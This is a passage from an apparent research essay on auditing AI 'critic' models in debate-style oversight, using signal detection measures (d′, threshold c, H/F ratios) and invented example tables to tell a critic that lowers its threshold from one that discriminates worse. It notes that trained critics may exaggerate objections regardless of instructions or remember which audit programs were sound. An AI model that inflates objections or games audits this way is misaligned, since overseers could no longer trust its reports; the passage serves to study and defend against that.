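A higher false alarm rate can come from a lower threshold or from lower ability. The developer can tell them apart using *H* and *F*, the shares of flawed and sound programs that draw an objection. Ability is again *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the threshold, Gupta and Tanwisuth use

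*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

which measures it from the midpoint between the two distributions. It is 0 for a critic with no leaning and negative for one that objects readily. (In the earlier notation, *c* = *k* − *d*′/2.) The table gives invented results for a neutral critic and three possible attackers:

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral critic | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
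| Attacker that only lowers its threshold | 94% | 45% | 1.68 | −0.71 |
| Attacker that discriminates less well | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.36 |
| Attacker that searches harder | 94% | 20% | 2.40 | −0.36 |

The first attacker needs a penalty or a stricter standard of evidence. A penalty would reduce the second attacker's false alarms but increase its misses, so the developer would do better to take away its side. The third attacker is what advocates of partisan search hope for, and it should keep its side. The developer shouldn't choose a rule by looking only at *c*, because the second and third attackers have the same value but need different rules.

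Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that the first pattern is the most likely for instructions alone. Average *c* was 0.55 when the instructions stressed answering and 0.30 when they stressed refusing. Average *d*′ varied less, from 2.25 when the instructions stressed relying on evidence to 2.46 when they stressed answering. But refusing a harmful request is a different task from finding a bug, and the three most advanced models in the study each judged only about 30 requests.

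An audit needs more than that. With 200 sound and 200 flawed programs, the neutral critic's *d*′ would be accurate to within about 0.3, which is enough to recognise the second attacker but not to detect a small loss of ability. If a critic raises no false alarms, its *d*′ needs a correction because *z*(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of programs, which turns 0 out of 200 into 0.25%.

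These formulas assume equal spreads, which Cacioli did not find in language models. The audit therefore also needs the critic's confidence in each objection, so that the developer can calculate *H* and *F* at several confidence levels and plot *H* against *F* for each role. If the attacker's points lie on the neutral critic's curve, only the threshold has moved. If they fall below it, the attacker has become less able.

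Dong and colleagues offer another check, based on scoring the strength of the evidence in each case. In an audit of critics, experts could grade how strongly each program's behaviour suggests a flaw, and the developer could plot how often the critic objects at each grade. A lower threshold for objecting moves the whole curve towards weaker evidence, while lower ability flattens it.

### Discounting a critic's objections

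After the audit, a judge can use the ratio *H*/*F* to decide how much an objection should count. The ratio is 4 for the neutral critic and about 2.1 for the attacker that only lowers its threshold. The judge should use this ratio rather than the audit's precision, which depends on how many flawed programs the developer chose to include. Among the audit's 400 programs, 68% of that attacker's objections concern a flawed program, but the share falls to 34% where only 20% of programs are flawed.

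Discounting every objection equally wastes information, because some kinds are much more reliable than others. Suppose the audit divides the same attacker's objections into those that name an input on which the program supposedly fails and those that don't:

| Objection | Flawed programs | Sound programs | Ratio | Chance of a flaw, if 20% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a failing input | 60% | 3% | 20 | 83% |
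| Names none | 34% | 42% | 0.8 | 17% |

The vague objection now counts slightly in the program's favour, and the judge can act on this without understanding the critic's argument. Having a simple script do the arithmetic would be safer, because models often give base rates too little or too much weight.

The judge can also use the audit to correct the attacker's severity grades by subtracting the average gap between the attacker's and the neutral critic's grades for real flaws. As before, this correction fails near the top of the scale.

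The discount applies only to the critic the developer audited. Farrag cites a test in which 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs, so a discount measured on one model can't be used for another. Training also changes a critic. A discount measured early in Kenton and colleagues' training, when the critic still made concessions, would later have left the judge far too trusting. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit during training, using new programs each time because the critic may remember which of the old ones were sound.

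The neutral condition is also less reliable for a trained critic, because training may have taught it to attack regardless of its instructions. If its reports are the same in all three roles, either it never exaggerates or it always does. The false alarm rate helps to distinguish these cases, as does comparing the critic with a copy of the same model from before the training, or with a copy rewarded for classifying answers correctly. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with that kind of reward, so the comparison is practical.
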